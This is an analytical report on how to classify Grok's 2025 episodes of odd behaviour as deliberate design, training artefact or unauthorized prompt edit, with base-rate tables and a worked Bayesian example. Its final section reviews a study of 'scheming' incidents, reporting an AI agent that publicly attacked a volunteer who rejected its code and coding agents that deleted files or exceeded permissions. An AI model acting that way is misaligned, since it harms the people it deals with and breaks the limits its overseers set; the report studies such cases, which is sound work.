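An xAI employee who changed Grok based on a guess at Musk's wishes would be like a waiter who clears plates before people have finished because the restaurant owner complains about slow tables. The owner never asked for this, though he may be pleased with the result. Under the Restatement, an employee has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the employer has conveyed to him, that the employer wants him to act as he does. Musk's posts about South Africa in May 2025 were not instructions about how Grok should answer questions on baseball, and it would have been a stretch to read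 them that way. By mid-July, after Musk had publicly promised to fix one of Grok's answers by morning, an engineer who made a similar edit unasked would have had a better excuse. An edit based on such a guess is best recorded as intended but made without authority, with a note that Musk's known opinions may have prompted it.

An informal order is easier to classify, provided somebody can prove it was given. If an executive with power over the product tells an engineer to add a line and skip the review, the behaviour is deliberate design because somebody with authority chose it. The reverse may have happened in the February case. If code reviewers approved the update without noticing the line, they made no decision about its content, so their approval alone shouldn't make the case one of deliberate design. It would be better to record the approval and leave open whether any manager wanted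 the line.

Weak controls don't by themselves make an unauthorized change deliberate. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it tightened its controls between the February and May edits. If it didn't, that was careless, but it doesn't mean xAI wanted another such edit, unless its managers left the prompt easy to edit because they liked the results. Carelessness may support a separate legal claim for negligent supervision. In a database, it belongs in a note about controls, because it makes another incident more likely but doesn't determine what an unauthorized line would say.

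A count of designed behaviour should list an instruction twice if it was removed and later restored. xAI had approved the "politically incorrect" line that it reportedly restored in July, but a company could also restore an unauthorized line. If xAI had knowingly restored the February line in the summer, the line would have been deliberate design from then on. In law, that ratification would also cover the employee's original edit. The count shouldn't follow the law here, because later approval can't change what anyone wanted in February, though it would make it harder to believe that the employee acted alone.

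Approval can also lapse. If a code update accidentally reactivated retired instructions on 7 July, as xAI says, its earlier approval no longer covered them.

The softer answers about Musk and Trump in April 2025 are harder to classify. If xAI engineered them, as The Decoder suspected, it approved something close to what the February line was meant to achieve. But a new edit with a similar purpose counts as a separate decision, with its own date.

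### The three episodes under each rule

| Episode | Design if someone meant it | Not designed unless the company chose it | Own category | Intent and authority separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: the line about Musk and Trump | Designed | Authority unverified; not designed if Babuschkin is right | Authority unverified; unauthorized change if Babuschkin is right | Intended; authority unverified |
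| May 2025: the South Africa replies | Designed | Authority unverified; not designed if xAI is right | Authority unverified; unauthorized change if xAI is right | Slant intended, off-topic replies perhaps not; authority unverified |
| July 2025: the praise of Hitler | Not designed | Not designed | Artefact | Not intended, as far as anyone knows; authority for the old instructions' return unverified |

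Only the rule based solely on intent gives a firm answer for February and May. Under the other rules, the score depends on who approved the edits.

Even if xAI put the instructions in on purpose, as Devin Kim's lawyers suggest, the praise of Hitler in July would still be an unwanted side effect, much like OpenAI's goblins.

The score would change if the behaviour being scored were Grok's general rudeness about politics, because somebody did write that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, and presumably intended it to act that way. In the statement Willison quotes, xAI refers to "undesired responses" and "undesired behavior". xAI thereby disowns what the lines did on 8 July, but not the decision to write them. A coder therefore has to specify the behaviour before scoring it.

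### Goals that the designers did not intend

These distinctions also matter for claims that an AI system has picked up a goal of its own in training, which often begin with behaviour that the developers say they never wanted. The MIT taxonomy has a category for AI systems that act against human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". If xAI's statement is true, Grok's behaviour in May would fit that description, since it kept returning to South Africa against the wishes of the company and of the users who complained. Grok was probably following an instruction somebody had typed, but someone who knew only that the behaviour was unwanted might conclude that training had given it a fixation.

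A goal that an AI's designers did not intend may still have been intended by someone else, such as an employee, an intruder or somebody who plants training data. An investigator has to rule those people out, as well as the designers, before attributing an unwanted goal to training.

Tracing a behaviour to a model's weights doesn't show that nobody intended it. An employee could change what a reward signal favours, and the resulting habit would look as if the model had developed it on its own. This could have happened with Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, although no public evidence suggests it did.

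## What a third category does to base rates

Between February and November 2025, Grok had eight episodes of odd behaviour for which somebody gave a cause. xAI openly approved one, the political edits of early July. It blamed unauthorized changes for two more, the February line about Musk and Trump and the South Africa replies in May. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted what happened in the other five. The share of "designed" episodes therefore depends mostly on how one classifies the two disputed ones.

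| Scoring rule | Designed episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design if somebody meant it | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Design only if the company chose it, believing xAI | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| Own category for unauthorized changes, believing xAI | 1 of 8, with 2 more unauthorized | 13%, with 25% unauthorized |
| Intent and authority separately | Between 1 and 3 of 8 | 13% to 38% |
| Disputed episodes left out | 1 of 6 | 17% |

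Counting every behaviour that somebody intended as designed gives three designed episodes, compared with one if we accept xAI's account. Leaving out the two disputed episodes isn't neutral, because it assumes that design is as common among them as among the rest. If Musk or a manager had ordered both edits, the true share would be 3 in 8, but a careful researcher who excluded them for lack of proof would report 1 in 6, less than half the true share.

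The number of episodes is also debatable. Grok's "MechaHitler" surname came from a meme about the Hitler posts, and Grok's own output linked its Holocaust answer to the May change. Merging each of these with its apparent source leaves six episodes. The share designed is then 3 in 6 if the disputed cases count as designed, 1 in 6 if they don't, and 1 in 4 if they are excluded. But xAI reportedly also restored Grok's "politically incorrect" line on 15 July, which was a second decision. Adding that to the original eight episodes makes the corresponding shares 4 in 9, 2 in 9 and 2 in 7.

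With so few cases, the percentages mean very little. Only one of the eight episodes was designed. Even if the eight were a random sample from a much larger set, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of designed cases would run from under 1% to about 53%.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot suddenly starts giving odd political answers in one product and stops a few hours later. The company says somebody changed the prompt without approval. The answers match the known opinions of the company's owner. This resembles the Grok episode of May 2025, but the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method and aren't estimates of what happened at xAI.

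An observer starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before hearing any details. For each new piece of evidence, they multiply each explanation's current probability by its likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. They then divide each of the three results by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Step | Design | Artefact | Unauthorized change |
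|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of a sudden, brief fault in one product | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability after this evidence | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood that the company claims an unauthorized change | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability after this evidence | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of content that matches the owner's views | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
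| Probability after this evidence | 0.59 | Under 0.01 | 0.40 |

In the first step, design gets 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.050, an artefact gets 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009, and an unauthorized change gets 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030. The total is 0.089, so the probability of design is 0.050 / 0.089, or about 0.56. The likelihoods reflect the expectation that companies usually keep features they chose for longer than an afternoon, and that a trained habit normally shows up wherever the model runs. An unapproved edit is much more likely to be short-lived, because colleagues remove it when they find it.

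The company's statement then makes an unauthorized change the most likely explanation. A company that had one would nearly always say so, while a company that had ordered the edit would sometimes claim it was unauthorized to escape blame. The 0.90 chance that a company would report an unauthorized change may be a little high, because if the experts who doubted Apple's account of its dictation fault were right, Apple had such a change and called it a technical problem.

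In the last step, deliberate design again becomes the most likely explanation. Managers would be quite likely to order something the owner agrees with, whereas employees who make secret edits in the example have all sorts of motives, including mischief and revenge.

Using the same figures, an observer who considered only design and artefact would be about 99% sure of design. Adding a third explanation with a prior of just 5% lowers that to 59%, because a sudden, brief fault is far more likely under an unauthorized change than under either of the other explanations.

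The result also depends heavily on a guess about staff motives. Babuschkin said that the February employee was trying to help. An employee like that would be about as likely as a manager to write something Musk would enjoy, so for such a person the 0.30 in the last step should be closer to 0.80. Using 0.80 gives design a probability of 0.36 and an unauthorized change 0.64, with the chatbot's behaviour and the company's statement unchanged.

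Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true, which they probably aren't. A company that had ordered a slant in its owner's favour would have more to hide than one that had ordered a silly joke, so it would probably be more willing to blame an employee. If it did so 60% of the time instead of 30%, the probability of design would be about 0.75. A sudden start, short duration and confinement to one product also overlap as evidence, so we count them as a single piece in the example.

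### Which past cases to compare

Past cases are the obvious source for the prior of 0.50 for design but, as with the school's fire alarm, the answer depends on which past cases one compares. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects versions of the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability, with which it is often associated, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

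Hájek's answer was to treat every probability as relative to a description of the case. There is then no single true probability that xAI ordered the May edit, only a probability given that it was a chatbot fault, another given that it was a prompt edit, and so on. This makes the puzzle less mysterious, but anyone judging the May edit must still choose a description. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise says the real difficulty is working out which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief.

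The widest class here would be odd behaviour by all chatbots. Nobody has a usable count of it. ChatGPT's goblins and flattery suggest that artefacts are common across the industry, but two cases that OpenAI chose to write about are hardly a survey. The narrower classes can at least be counted:

| Reference class | Company chose it, believing xAI | Somebody meant it | Disputed cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
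| All eight Grok episodes of 2025 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Those attributed to the system prompt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Those that favoured Musk or his views | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

All three classes are defensible. Sudden prompt changes best match how the February and May episodes happened, and changes that favour the owner best match why people were suspicious of them. But a class that matches the new case more closely contains fewer examples, and in a small enough class one more example can completely change the base rate.

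More data would help somewhat. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A researcher with thousands of well-documented chatbot faults could test whether a fault's match with the owner's opinions predicts that management ordered the change. Eight faults, most of them explained only by the company, are not enough for that test.

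### The boost to Musk's posts in 2023

The class of changes that favour the owner includes an earlier case involving Twitter's ranking software rather than a chatbot. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* reports that Musk demanded changes in February 2023 because President Biden's Super Bowl post had outdone his. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk sent Twitter's engineers an urgent request for help with "engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on the problem. Elon Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

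By Monday afternoon Twitter had released code that let all of Musk's posts bypass the filters meant to pick out the best content, and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", but Platformer's sources said it applied only to Musk. People who opened the app that day found a dozen or more of his posts and replies near the top.

Platformer relied on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk dismissed the article as "bogus" and said he was going after a "disgruntled employee" who he claimed was its source. However, he had responded to the uproar on Monday by promising "adjustments" to the algorithm. Nickels (2023) reported in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach of Elon Musk's tweets* that figures a researcher at Queensland University of Technology collected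 from Twitter's own data service seemed to support the story.

The engineers had a technical reason to investigate, since some internal estimates suggested that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should. That could justify a repair, but it doesn't explain a special multiplier for one account, so the change looks like deliberate design in Musk's favour.

Adding this case to the five Grok episodes that favoured Musk raises the share that the company chose from 1 in 5 to 2 in 6. The case matters more than that small increase, because it shows that Musk had been willing to order such a change and that his staff could make it within a day, which makes an order in February or May 2025 more plausible.

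It also makes it easier to believe that an employee acted without being asked. Platformer had reported that, shortly before the Super Bowl, Musk fired a senior engineer who told him his posts were getting fewer views partly because people were losing interest in him. Anyone at xAI who knew that story might have wanted to deal with an embarrassing chatbot before Musk noticed it.

Nobody from xAI has come forward to say that a manager wanted the Grok edits, whereas news of an order involving about 80 people reached a reporter by the next day. This counts slightly in xAI's favour. It is some evidence against an order that many people knew about, but very weak evidence against a private request to one engineer, which is all that a one-line edit would have needed.

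### Cases that never reach a count

Any list of known episodes leaves out the changes that nobody noticed, and some kinds of change are easier to notice than others. Suppose a company approves ten subtle slants in a year and employees make ten clumsy edits without approval. If users spot two of the approved slants and eight of the unapproved edits, design will account for 20% of known cases but 50% of all cases. The record for Grok may be skewed in this way, because an edit that makes a chatbot talk about South African farmers under baseball videos is very easy to notice. The Decoder suspected a quieter change in April 2025, when Grok stopped naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation, but that change has no official cause and so isn't among the eight episodes counted in this report.

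Announced features are missing from the count for a different reason. Grok's "Unhinged Mode" was odd behaviour by design, but nobody demanded an explanation because xAI had already advertised it. Including all such features would considerably raise the share of cases explained by deliberate design. Whether they belong in the count depends on its purpose. Someone trying to explain an unexplained fault should probably leave them out, since the company would normally have acknowledged a deliberate feature.

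Companies also tend to explain unauthorized edits only after the changes become public. xAI commented on the February and May edits once users had found them. If a reviewer at any AI company stopped a similar edit before it went live, the public would probably never hear of it. The known cases are therefore the ones that got past a company's controls and attracted attention, so we can't use them to estimate how often employees attempt such changes.

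The eight episodes aren't independent either. They involve one company, one owner and closely related models, and some of them directly affected others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases would carry the same information. If the Grok episodes had a correlation of 0.5 with one another (again an invented figure), the standard formula would count the eight as fewer than two independent cases. We could learn far more about chatbots in general from eight faults at eight companies.

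### A second claim from the same company

One natural reaction to xAI's second claim of an unauthorized change is that a company with such poor controls was bound to have this happen twice. Another is that xAI reused the excuse because it had worked once.

Suppose that after the February claim someone thought there was a 60% chance that xAI was honest and had decent controls, a 25% chance that it was honest but had weak controls, and a 15% chance that its story was false. Suppose they also put the chance of another such claim within three months at 2% if xAI was honest and had decent controls, and at 30% in either of the other cases. After the May claim, the same multiplication as before gives 9% for decent controls, 57% for weak controls and 34% for a false story. The probabilities of weak controls and a false story have both more than doubled, but their ratio is still 5 to 3. The second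 claim is strong evidence that something was wrong at xAI, but it helps distinguish weak controls from a false story only if one of them makes a repeat more likely than the other does.

The content of the two known edits probably does little to show whether employees acted on their own or on orders from above. If anyone at xAI could change the prompt, the edits should vary over time and include some jokes at Musk's expense. Both leaned in Musk's favour, but two edits are too few to establish a pattern, and employees eager to please him would produce the same pattern as orders would.

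Weak controls have more independent support than a false story. Babuschkin himself said a reviewer missed the February line. Days after the May episode, an xAI engineer accepted an outsider's "white genocide" edit on GitHub, and in July an update apparently brought back retired instructions by accident. There is little public evidence for a false story beyond a plausible motive. Weak controls therefore seem more likely, but they don't rule out a false story, because if anyone at the company could have edited the prompt, a manager who ordered an edit could easily blame somebody else.

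If xAI's February account of an unauthorized change was true, the prior for another in May should be well above 5%. But a false account in February ought to make us more suspicious of the one in May, so anyone who raises the prior without checking the February account has assumed part of what they were trying to find out.

### How a large incident study screens its cases

A much bigger collection may not solve the problem of small numbers. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London identified 698 incidents from posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They were looking for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's user, developer or deployer intends. The study also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only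 covert or only misaligned, so many of the 698 incidents aren't scheming in the full sense.

The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that gave clear evidence of the behaviour, and scheming-like conduct had to be a more plausible explanation than ordinary error. The team merged reports of the same event, which reduced the 895 posts scoring 5 or higher to 698 incidents. Most of these (516) scored 5, and only one scored 8.

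To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 against their agreed ratings. Those are good scores, but the experts and Claude all read the same posts. If a post doesn't mention that somebody had edited the chatbot's instructions, they could all agree and still be wrong about the cause.

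Changes made by staff have no clear place in this scheme. The scoring form has boxes for reasons to discount a post, including mundane errors, complaints about political bias, and jailbreaks or other misuse by users, but none for a change by someone at the company. The rubric gives a low score to behaviour that could easily be "an artefact of prompting", and a scorer might take that to cover an operator's prompt as well as a user's. But users can't normally see the operator's prompt, so their posts would seldom give the scorer reason to suspect that it caused the behaviour.

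The February and May edits happened before the study began collecting posts, and it's hard to say how they would have scored. The model might have excluded both as complaints about political bias. Or it might have counted them, since Grok was quietly discarding evidence in February and ignoring what users had asked in May. Counting them is quite possible under the definition of misalignment, because an edit the company didn't want makes the chatbot act against its developer's intentions.

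The incident that scored 8 shows that the researchers knew prompts could matter. An AI agent submitted code to a popular software project, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave like that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used this to argue that the agent had gone beyond what its owner intended. Very few posts come with a prompt to check, and for a commercial chatbot, only the company could supply one.

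Four of the posts that the team merged into one incident were about Grok "admitting deliberate deception". A confession like this is poor evidence of what caused the behaviour, as Grok's shifting explanations in May 2025 showed.

Unauthorized prompt edits probably account for few of the 698 incidents. Many of the study's examples involve coding agents that deleted files or exceeded their permissions while working for one person, and a secret edit by someone at the developer would be an unlikely explanation for those. It is a more plausible explanation when a widely used chatbot suddenly behaves oddly with everyone. One edit could produce hundreds of posts about different conversations, and the procedure for merging duplicates, which relies mainly on similar wording and on matching products and actions, might not merge them all into one incident.

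The 698 incidents can't supply a base rate either. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many interactions passed without trouble, and that many users who see something odd never report it. They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while posts passing the first screen grew only 1.7 times, but they allow that heavier use of AI agents or changes in what people report could explain the difference. Even a perfect count would cover only behaviour that looked like scheming. Working out how much of it came from a person's unapproved edit would require a record of who last changed the system's instructions, which in most cases would be unknown.
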